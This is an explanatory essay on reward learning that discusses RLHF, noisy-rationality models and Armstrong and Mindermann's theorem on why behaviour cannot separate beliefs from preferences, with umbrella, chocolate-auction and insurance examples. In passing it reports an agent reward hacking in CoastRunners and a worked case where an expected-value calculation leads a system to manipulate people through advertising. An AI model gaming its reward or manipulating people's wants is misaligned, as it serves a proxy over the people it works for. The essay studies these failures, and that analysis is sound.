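# Separating Beliefs from Preferences in Reward Learning, and the Value Judgements It Takes

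## What reward learning tries to separate, and what a normative stance is

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose and rate. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. For example, "drive considerately" and "give a helpful answer" are hard to specify, but most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. People's choices depend on their beliefs and how they feel at the time as well as on their preferences, so a designer who wants to learn only the preferences must decide which parts of the signal to remove, and on what grounds.

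### From reward functions to human feedback

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or output, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and the agent uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Handwritten reward functions often fail to capture what the designer meant. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the game CoastRunners, where an agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

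Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, say a taxi driver's routes, and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers often prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a reward function can carry over to new surroundings and is usually a shorter and more robust description of the task. Copying the routes would be simpler, but a copy cannot outperform the driver and may be useless in another city.

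In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people give judgements instead of demonstrations. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual procedure for language models in four steps. The people who judge, called annotators, rank several outputs. If more than one annotator has ranked the same output, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then fit a reward model that can score any output, and train the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Judging is easier than demonstrating. It also helps because people often do not behave the way they would want a machine to behave, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

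*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two items on the screen, while in a demonstration they are everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running. One formula can then connect all of these acts to a reward function.

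### The choice formula and noisy rationality

For a choice between two options, the formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: ten extra points for both options change nothing, a harmless ambiguity in any learned reward. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to short film clips of an agent's behaviour, with the reward summed over each clip as its score. Reward there is a latent factor, a hidden quantity that explains the judgements. Training consists of adjusting the reward model until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

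Most work adds one parameter, β, which multiplies the gap between the options' scores. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, they always take the higher-scoring option. The assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors is called noisy or Boltzmann rationality. Kaufmann and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that a person sees each option's worth with a random error added and takes whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula. Jeon and colleagues instead suppose only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available. The formula is the least committal distribution that satisfies this, and a wider margin means a lower β.

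A designer cannot estimate β from choices alone, because a reward gap of 1 with β at 1 produces the same 73% choice probability as a gap of 0.5 with β at 2. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task whose rewards the designer already knows.

The larger assumption is that errors have no direction. For any β above zero, the option that someone picks more than half the time must have the higher score. Changing β changes the size of the gap between the scores but not which is higher, so if most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as something they want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects to a fixed β because it treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise, when many are systematic. The paper instead gives each comparison its own β. A language model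 estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped the chosen answer, and as that estimate rises, β falls towards zero, until the comparison hardly counts. In tests on data where the biased answer won three times out of four, models trained this way favoured biased answers less often than models trained in the ordinary way. The method only reduces the weight of suspect choices, so the correction has to come from other comparisons in the data.

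Noisy rationality works better in practice than this argument might suggest. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. A lower β treats each choice as weaker evidence about the reward, but the model still doesn't represent what the chooser believes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds those beliefs by replacing the true rewards in the formula with the chooser's current estimate of them. This requires the further assumption that the estimate converges on the truth over time, which is false for an annotator with a lasting misconception.

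### An invented example: the reassuring answer

Suppose an annotator compares many pairs of answers to medical questions, where answer A is reassuring and answer B is blunt. She picks A 73% of the time, so the formula, with β at 1, gives A a reward about 1 higher than B's. At least three explanations of her choices would produce that gap.

She may care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2, and falsely believe that A is more accurate by 0.5 units, which gives A an advantage of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Or she may have no view about accuracy and value comfort, with a weight of 1, where A is more comforting by one unit. Or she may be indifferent between the answers when calm, but a passing fear prompted by the subject adds 1 to the reassuring one.

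All three accounts fit her choices equally well. They come apart when something changes. Suppose that B is in fact more accurate by 0.5 and that she learns this, or suppose instead that her fear subsides:

| Account of her choices | Picks A now | Picks A once she knows B is more accurate | Picks A once the fear has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about accuracy | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Value placed on comfort | 73% | 73% | 73% |
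| Passing fear | 73% | 73% | 50% |

If the mistaken belief explains her choices, correcting it reverses them, and she now chooses B 73% of the time. If she chose as she did because she values comfort, correcting the belief changes nothing. If she chose out of fear, she has no preference once the fear passes.

The gap could also come half from the belief and half from comfort. Even a designer who knew that a false belief explained all of it would not know how much she cares about accuracy, because a weight of 1 on a believed difference of 1 and a weight of 4 on a believed difference of 0.25 both produce a gap of 1. After the correction, she would choose B 88% of the time if the weight were 4, but only 62% if it were 1. More choices of the same sort, made under the same belief and in the same mood, would fix the 73% more precisely but would not rule out any of these explanations. Armstrong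 and Mindermann prove a far more general result of this kind, in which every possible reward function fits the same behaviour.

The designer can collect more evidence by asking the annotator which answer she thinks is more accurate, showing her the medical literature and having her choose again, or repeating the session on another day. Such experiments can separate the three accounts, at least in a case this simple. But even if they show that she chose the answer because it was more comforting, the designer still has to decide whether a medical assistant should trade accuracy for comfort.

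### Why designers separate the components at all

The difference between this annotator's beliefs and her preferences matters for a system that answers patients, because its reward model will score answers she never saw, for people who do not share her beliefs. It would not matter if the system only had to predict her next choice. If she was mistaken about accuracy, training on her raw choices passes the mistake on to patients. Horter and colleagues give a clinical parallel in which a physician who anchors on an early diagnosis of asthma may discount later signs of heart failure, and a model trained on such judgements can reproduce or amplify the error.

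There is evidence that beliefs affect stated preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant change in which behaviour the participants preferred, though their goals had presumably stayed the same.

Separating beliefs from preferences matters more when annotators disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one large RLHF project in which annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, even after a screening procedure. The match with the invented figure is a coincidence, since two people who each independently pick A 73% of the time would agree on only about 61% of pairs. Modelling the annotators' choices as a single score with random noise treats all of their disagreement, which is more than a quarter of cases, as error,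 whether they differed over facts or over what they value.

Separating beliefs from preferences also carries a risk, because a designer who treats the annotator's taste for comfort as a bias and removes it may be discarding a preference the annotator meant to express.

### Three things called normative

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumptions" to mean the assumptions a learner must add to the data to tell a person's goals from their errors. Other writers on RLHF use "normative" differently, and three uses matter here.

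One is a **standard of rationality**, which defines what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues use an example from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is an error under probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Few people would dispute the standard in this case. Horter and colleagues also list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to equal gains as a bias, but it is less clear that this is a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues use a different kind of standard, under which an annotator's beliefs about an agent are ideal if the preferences formed on them lead to the best policy that training can reach.

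Researchers disagree about how much of a normative standard the choice formula implies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the thesis that maximising a utility function roughly describes how people behave from the thesis that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes only a modest claim for the formula. It presents the Bradley–Terry model as a convenient likelihood for comparisons, not as a claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found utility maximisation, explicit or implicit, in 87% of the alignment papers it sampled and calls the assumptions behind it value-laden. These last two views are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. When the formula is fitted to choices, it describes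 them, and further choices can contradict that description. Once designers train a system to maximise the fitted score, they are treating the ranking that underlies the noisy choices as the one to pursue, and a good fit does not justify that step.

Another use concerns **authority**, meaning whose judgement, or which of a person's judgements, should guide the system. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might. He recommends splitting annotation into parts and choosing the role for each. Annotators would supply evidence about facts when judging a medication dosage, supply evidence about community standards when judging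 offensiveness, and apply the designers' own preferences when judging tone. On that approach, better evidence would override the annotator's view of which medical answer is accurate, but whether to override her taste for reassurance is a separate decision.

The remaining use is a claim about **what is good for the person**. Confusion is easy here because, as Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences*, the reinforcement learning literature uses "value" both for a numerical estimate of future reward and for a moral or ethical principle. A high score shows that an answer tends to win comparisons, but not that it does the reader any good.

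These commitments can vary independently. The annotator may know that B is more accurate and still prefer A because it is comforting. Judged by accuracy, she has made no factual error, but the designers may still decide that physicians or patients should settle how the system answers. And a patient who is entitled to choose reassurance could be worse off for it if the blunt answer would have sent them to a doctor in time.

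## One pattern of behaviour fits every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that every reward function fits the same behaviour if the learner assumes nothing about how people's wants produce their actions. Most of their paper deals with the harder question of whether the learner could avoid this problem by preferring simple explanations, and their argument on that question is less complete.

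### The theorem

The setting consists of a set of states, the actions available to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reward function R takes values from −1 to 1, and the policy π assigns a single action to each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. Everything rational or irrational about the person is part of p, including forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs.

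A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would do exactly what this person does. To make the learner's position as favourable as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows the whole policy and environment. It can therefore already predict everything the person will do, and would learn nothing from watching for longer.

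Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that for every planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. Observing π therefore rules out only the planners that cannot produce it, and rules out no reward function.

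Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. One is that all rewards can be shifted or rescaled, which is harmless. Another is that different rewards can make the same policy optimal in one environment, but a learner can tell these rewards apart by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. This doesn't work when the agent may be irrational, because its planner may go wrong in a different way in each environment.

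Knowing the type of planner helps but may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that give later rewards less weight, but not at the usual constant rate per step. Hyperbolic discounting is one example, and it seems to describe people better than a constant rate does. Skalse and Abate found that the behaviour of agents with non-constant discount rates generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward functions to identify the best policies for them.

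### Four wrong explanations that fit

To see what the wrong pairs look like, suppose a woman takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. She also leaves it at home on rainy mornings when she is late. A sensible explanation is that getting wet has a reward of −1 for her, carrying the umbrella has a reward of −0.2, and she picks the better action, except that she forgets the umbrella when she is late.

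Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including hers:

- The indifferent planner returns π for any input. Paired with a reward of zero everywhere, it describes a woman who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. On this account she is perfectly rational and wants, for its own sake, to do exactly what she does, including getting wet when late.
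- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Paired with −R_π, it also reproduces her behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel. She now hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

The same double negation works on the sensible pair. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (−p, −R) describes a woman who wants to get wet and to carry umbrellas, but who reliably chooses against her own wishes unless she is late.

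These pairs predict her behaviour identically, but they matter very differently once a machine takes the reward function and acts on it. Suppose that the sensible explanation is true and that the machine chooses for her on one morning of each kind. Regret is the amount of reward she loses compared with the best possible choices:

| Reward function the machine maximises | Rain | Dry | Rain, late | Regret |
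|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | take | leave | take | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | either | either | either | 0 to 1.8 |
| R_π, a reward for what she does | take | leave | leave | 0.8 |
| −R_π | leave | take | take | 1.0 |
| Sensible, reversed | leave | take | leave | 1.8 |

A machine that maximises R_π copies her, including her forgetfulness, so it loses the advantage over imitation that made reward learning attractive. Maximising the reversed reward leads to the worst possible outcome in the example.

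### The half-maximal regret bound

A cautious machine might look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward function is the true one. A result by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how far this can succeed. They considered agents that see a reward signal which may differ from the true reward. If any true reward and any distortion are possible, then for every policy π

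max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of following π when R is the true reward. In words, every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Since any distortion is allowed, both can produce the same signal, so the agent behaves the same way under either. If it collects G under R over t steps, it collects t − G under the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy could collect under R, and m the least. The agent's regret under R is M − G. Under the mirror image the best possible total is t − m, so its regret there is (t − m) − (t − G), which equals G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the environment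 where M − m is largest gives the bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to behaviour by treating the person's policy as the distorted signal and her reward function as the truth behind it. In the umbrella example, any policy's regrets under the sensible reward and its reverse add up to 1.8, so at least one of them must be 0.9 or more. Copying her policy gives a regret of 0.8 if she wants to stay dry and 1.0 if she wants to get wet.

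The bound covers the worst case, so it treats a woman who longs to be soaked the same as one who doesn't, regardless of how likely each is. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every distortion removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. Even when they assume that some states are safe from distortion and that at most a fixed number of others are affected, they can construct cases in which two natural kinds of learner come close to the worst possible regret. One of these learners uses the signal only as evidence about the true reward, but it cannot find out which states are affected. Extra assumptions help only if they let the learner work out where the errors are.

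The ambiguity can also give a system a reason to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann take the case of manipulative advertising, after which people buy the product. One compatible pair describes rational people who now want it, and another describes people with their old wants whose judgement has been overridden. Suppose the system gives the first reading a probability of only 1%. Serving people's old wants is worth 10. Manipulating them towards something very easy to supply would be worth 500 if the first reading is right and 6 if it is wrong. The expected value of manipulation is then 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94, and the system manipulates. (The figures are invented, but the calculation is theirs.)

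### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Theorems of this kind, known as No Free Lunch theorems, usually stop being an obstacle once the learner prefers simpler hypotheses. A woman who wants to stay dry but sometimes forgets sounds simpler than one who wants to get wet and always fails. To test this intuition, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

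The argument starts from any compatible pair (p, R). One short instruction, "apply p to R", produces the policy π. A few more use π to build either an indifferent planner with the zero reward or the greedy planner with the reward function R_π. The greedy planner needs little more than a loop through the available actions and a comparison. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the conversion takes 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

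The length of a program depends on its language, so Armstrong and Mindermann put a condition on the language. They call it c-reasonable if each of these conversions, and the double negation, adds at most c bits to the length of a pair, and reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough". They prove that in a c-reasonable language the three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and the reversed pair lies within c bits of the sensible one.

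Ordinary programming languages easily meet the condition, which requires only loops, comparisons and minus signs. The choice of language still matters, because in some languages the program for the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every rival program is very long. The shortest program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. However, a language that gave the sensible pair a short name would already contain the answer, because its designer would have supplied the missing assumption.

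Measuring something other than program length doesn't help much either. One might also penalise running time, because the greedy pair seems wasteful when computing R_π means running the person's policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair runs no more slowly than the policy. They also sketch a way to speed up the other two pairs if the planner may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial component. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by using the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest.

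### What is proved and what is conjectured

Simplicity misleads the learner only if the sensible pair is also clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and describe their support as mostly qualitative. The proofs leave open the possibility that the sensible pair is simpler. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might work by calculating what she wants and when she forgets. Each degenerate pair would then contain that program and be slightly longer than the sensible pair, though still within c bits of it.

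A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. "Within c bits" is therefore compatible with enormous odds in either direction, and the claim that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs depends on the conjecture.

The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture in the same way. A program that searches for the lowest score is no longer than one that searches for the highest, and a penalty for getting wet takes no more space to write than a reward for it, so there is no general reason for the sensible pair to be shorter than the reversed one. Adding two cancelling minus signs to a physical theory would do no harm, because physicists use the whole theory to make predictions. But a reward learner takes only R from the pair and maximises it, so reversing the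 sign would make it pursue the opposite goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for their conjecture. One is that human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their behaviour would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. The sensible pair can be used to calculate how far a person falls short of their own goals in each state, whereas for the degenerate pairs the result is the same in every state. This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture depends only on the difference between them.

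Their argument from the variability of human judgement is more relevant, because it concerns information that the behaviour does not contain. American and Indian participants explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that a particular judge would accept therefore contains facts about the judge as well as the person being judged. But it doesn't follow that every acceptable decomposition is long, and one of them might still be the shortest.

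The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring values from behaviour without finding one. The paper describes this as only suggestive, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest program that exists, which may be one that nobody has thought of.

Whether the conjecture holds seems to depend on what produces human behaviour. If wants and plans generate most of what people do, including them should shorten a description of behaviour, as laws of motion shorten a table of planetary positions. If behaviour comes instead from many habits and reflexes, the shortest program for it may have no component that resembles a reward function.

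### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a numerical example in which a person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The person values one kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, which moves the person's bid up or down by €10. The announcer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

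Someone who prefers milk chocolate, and whose bids follow the random number, will bid €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20. Someone who prefers dark chocolate could make the same four bids if words also affected them. The word "sweet" would raise their bid for milk from €30 to €40, and the word "sour" would lower their bid for dark from €40 to €30. The random number would then move each bid up or down by €10.

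Each of these shifts might be an error, or it might reflect something the person enjoys. Perhaps they get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they have just heard, and perhaps chocolate described as sweet really does taste better to them. Armstrong's toy model contains six combinations that produce identical bids:

| Underlying taste | Effect of the random number | Effect of the description |
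|---|---|---|
| Milk | enjoyment | none |
| Milk | bias | none |
| Dark | enjoyment | bias |
| Dark | bias | bias |
| Dark | enjoyment | enjoyment |
| Dark | bias | enjoyment |

A shop that wanted to please this customer would need to know which row is true. If the description has no effect, the shop should send milk chocolate. If the description is a bias, the shop should send dark. If the description gives real enjoyment, milk chocolate labelled "sweet" is worth €40 and dark chocolate labelled "sour" is worth €30, so the shop should send milk with these labels but dark in plain wrappers.

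Letting the bidder choose the random number would not settle whether they enjoy matching numbers or have an anchoring bias. Armstrong expects someone who enjoys matching numbers to choose 0, because that makes a low price satisfying to name. Someone with the bias would choose their own valuation to cancel the effect, or pick a number at random if they were unaware of it. But if the bidder chooses their own valuation, we can still keep the enjoyment theory by adding another preference, a taste for naming one's true valuation when asked. This addition looks contrived, but Armstrong thinks it looks that way only because we already assume that people want money, use it fairly efficiently, and either notice the bias or think the number irrelevant. A learner without those assumptions would not treat the addition as complicated.

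He also claims that treating people as fully rational will always be the simpler explanation. That claim relies on the unproved conjecture, but his narrower point does not. Within the table, the experiment does separate the rows where the number gives enjoyment from those where it is a bias. It works because the table is closed, so nobody may add new wants after the results come in. The tests proposed for the medical annotator worked for the same reason, since they compared three explanations whose predictions were fixed in advance.

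### The information argument

Armstrong has also put the case without any reference to program length. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, even their behaviour in every possible situation. The learner must get the difference from somewhere else. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express this as an inequality:

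H(R, p) > H(π)

Here H is entropy, which measures an observer's uncertainty in bits. The reward function and the planner together determine the policy, but when several pairs lead to the same policy, knowing the policy isn't enough to identify the pair. If the six rows of the chocolate table are equally likely, someone who has seen every bid still needs about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information to know which row is true.

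The inequality is correct, but it proves less than the name "information argument" suggests, because entropy measures uncertainty over a range of possibilities, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of one description. An observer who knows the policy still needs a rule for choosing among the pairs, such as preferring the simplest. The conjecture was meant to answer whether that is a good rule. Scientists also need a rule for choosing whenever several theories predict the same data.

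### Asking people, or reading psychology

The theorem assumes that the learner sees only the policy. Saying what you want is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes everything the woman would say about umbrellas. The greedy pair fits her words as easily as her actions, by giving her a reward for saying them. To use her statements as evidence, the learner has to assume that people's reports about themselves are mostly true. Using regret as evidence requires a similar assumption. *Normative assumptions*, another of Armstrong's posts, considers using labelled examples to train the learner to discount lies and self-deception, but people have to write the labels, so this method depends on another set of human judgements. Information about how the brain reaches a decision does go beyond the policy, and *Anchoring vs Taste* explores using it.

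Armstrong's information argument includes a more ambitious shortcut. If an AI already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether a reader who understands human concepts would extract the right assumptions from this research. The reply, apparently Armstrong's, was no, though he expected the result to be "much more in the right ballpark than other approaches" and thought it might be refined.

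That seems a fair estimate. The literature contains a great deal about anchoring, forgetting and misjudged probabilities, and a learner that used those findings would rule out the degenerate pairs at once. But the field has open disputes. Elqayam and Evans (2011), for example, argue that theories of reasoning should describe how people think without grading them against a norm. A learner instructed to trust psychologists would need some way to handle those who don't classify answers as mistakes. The instruction to trust the field is also an assumption that nobody could derive from watching the woman with the umbrella.

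### Is the missing assumption a value judgement?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless one adds a further assumption. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also state the problem in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the learner has to sum over planners,

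P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and it can't do so without P(p), a prior probability for each planner.

The comparison with Hume is weaker than the theorem. If the woman wants to stay dry, that is a fact about her, so inferring her wants from her behaviour goes from one "is" to another. P(p) is also a factual matter, because it concerns the psychology of how people turn wants into actions. One candidate for it comes from work on "resource rationality", the idea that people make the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach relies on a factual assumption they say is certainly false, that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" arises at the next step, when a designer decides that the machine ought to pursue what she wants, which the theorem does not address.

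In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong applies the word "normative" to any assumption that distinguishes between pairs with the same policy, so the term covers factual claims as well as value judgements. Under that definition, "people forget things when they are in a hurry" is normative, although a psychologist could test it. The examples in Gorman and Armstrong are also mixed. They include the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, as well as the assumption that moral values take priority over matters of taste, which is plainly a value judgement.

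Some of the missing assumptions appear to be evaluative, though. Anyone who calls anchoring a bias is judging that a random number shouldn't affect a price. *Normative assumptions* describes rationality as logic plus a theory of what shouldn't matter. We don't call people inconsistent for wanting cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because we accept that the time of day can matter. *Three anchorings* replaces the random number with a rude seller. Armstrong hasn't run the experiment, but he is confident that people would offer the rude seller less, and he expects more disagreement about whether that is a bias. The price moves in the same way in both cases, but people disagree about whether rudeness is a good reason to pay less.

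Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, but their own evidence shows that those judgements vary between cultures and even within one person. A designer who aims at a reasonable decomposition therefore has to choose whose judgements count, and cannot settle this by observing the person being modelled.

Whether the word "sweet" makes chocolate taste better to the chocolate buyer is a question of fact, which blind tastings, the buyer's reports and perhaps brain measurements can help answer. If it does, the shop must still make a value judgement about whether it should supply enjoyment that comes from a label or send the dark chocolate in a plain wrapper.

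## Bets: separating what a person thinks likely from what they have at stake

The explanations of the umbrella woman's behaviour differed on how well she pursued her goals. But even if a learner knows that someone pursues her goals perfectly, with no forgetting and no errors of reasoning, her choices don't reveal what she believes, because a bet depends both on how likely she thinks an event is and on how much the winnings would be worth to her if it happened. Decision theorists have worked on this problem, called state-dependent utility, since at least 1961.

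### A rational chooser with a hidden stake

In this field a "state" is a way the world might turn out, such as "he recovers". A bet f pays an amount f(s) in each state s. On the standard account, a rational person ranks bets by their expected utility, which is a sum over all the states:

EU(f) = Σ μ(s) × u_s(f(s))

Here μ(s) is the probability she gives to state s, and u_s(x) is what a payment of x would be worth to her in that state. The utility u has a subscript because the same payment may be worth more to her in one state than in another.

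Now take any other probabilities ν(s), none of them zero, and rescale the utilities state by state:

v_s(x) = (μ(s) / ν(s)) × u_s(x)

Multiplying ν(s) by v_s(x) gives μ(s) × u_s(x), so every bet has the same expected utility as before and she makes the same choices. Even a learner that observed every choice she would make between bets could not distinguish μ from ν.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

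At that price, the policy costs her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. She would much rather have money when she can spend it with him, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her limit of $10,000 therefore fits her real belief that he has a 10% chance of recovering, since 0.1 × 81 × 10,000 equals 0.9 × 1 × 90,000. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, the same limit would mean she was 90% confident of his recovery.

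Many other combinations lead to the same limit:

| Chance she gives to recovery | Worth of a dollar if he recovers, relative to if he doesn't |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1/11 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 81 |

The top row describes a woman who is almost sure that he will recover, but would badly need money for his care if he didn't. Her choices determine only the product of probability and stake, not either one separately, much as the medical annotator's choices didn't determine how much weight she put on accuracy.

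Paying the wife for an accurate forecast doesn't help. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common method, she states a probability and loses money in proportion to the square of the difference between it and the outcome. She does best by saying 90%, because losing a dollar hurts her 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't.

### When predicting her bets is not enough

Some theorists reply that the ambiguity is harmless, because every row of the table predicts the same bets. They treat the probabilities as part of a convenient formula that needn't match what she believes. That may be good enough for an insurer setting a price. In Tsakas's counterexample, the husband's employer relies on the wife's opinion and will extend her husband's contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80%. If the employer infers 90% from her bets, he will extend the contract even though she expects her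 husband to stay paralysed.

An adviser who tried to correct her beliefs could do more harm. Suppose the doctors put the chance of recovery at 60%, a figure that is not in Tsakas's example. An adviser who assumes she has no special stake will think she is overconfident at 90% and tell her that the policy is worth up to $40,000. But she was not overconfident, and given her real stake, learning the doctors' figure should reduce the most she would pay from $10,000 to about $800.

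Tsakas also sees a problem for research on wishful thinking. If partisans would enjoy money more after their side won an election, they would bet as if they were more confident of winning than they are, and an economist might mistake this for a distorted belief.

### How Savage obtains a unique probability

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 lists axioms, or rules, for choosing between bets, and shows that exactly one set of probabilities represents anyone who obeys them. Two of the axioms limit how preferences can depend on the state. A person who prefers one prize to another must prefer it in every state, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The wife obeys both, because she prefers more money to less whether or not he recovers, and she would rather bet on his recovery than against it whatever the prize. The theorem therefore applies to her, and it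 gives a 90% probability that he recovers.

The probabilities are unique only if utility is required to be the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the rescaled versions satisfy the same axioms, so the wife's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the version with constant utility. Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 theorem adds prizes with known odds, like roulette tickets, but comparing her bet with such a ticket still measures her stake along with her belief. She is indifferent between $100 if her husband recovers and a ticket with a 90% chance of $100. The ticket can pay out whether or not he recovers, and nine-tenths of its value to her comes from the state in which he does. Savage wrote to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

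Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that the unique probability depends on which outcomes the analyst treats as constant, meaning the same in every state. Baccelli illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the government wins an election and half a euro if it loses. Suppose also that a voter values dollars in proportion to their number, and is indifferent between receiving $100 if the government wins and $100 if it loses. An analyst who treats $100 as the same prize in both cases concludes that she gives each result a 50% chance. But €100 will be worth $100 if the government wins and $200 if it loses, so she values a €100 bet on the government losing twice as much as a €100 bet on it winning. An analyst who treats €100 as the constant prize applies the theorem just as correctly, and concludes that she gives the government a one-in-three chance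 of winning.

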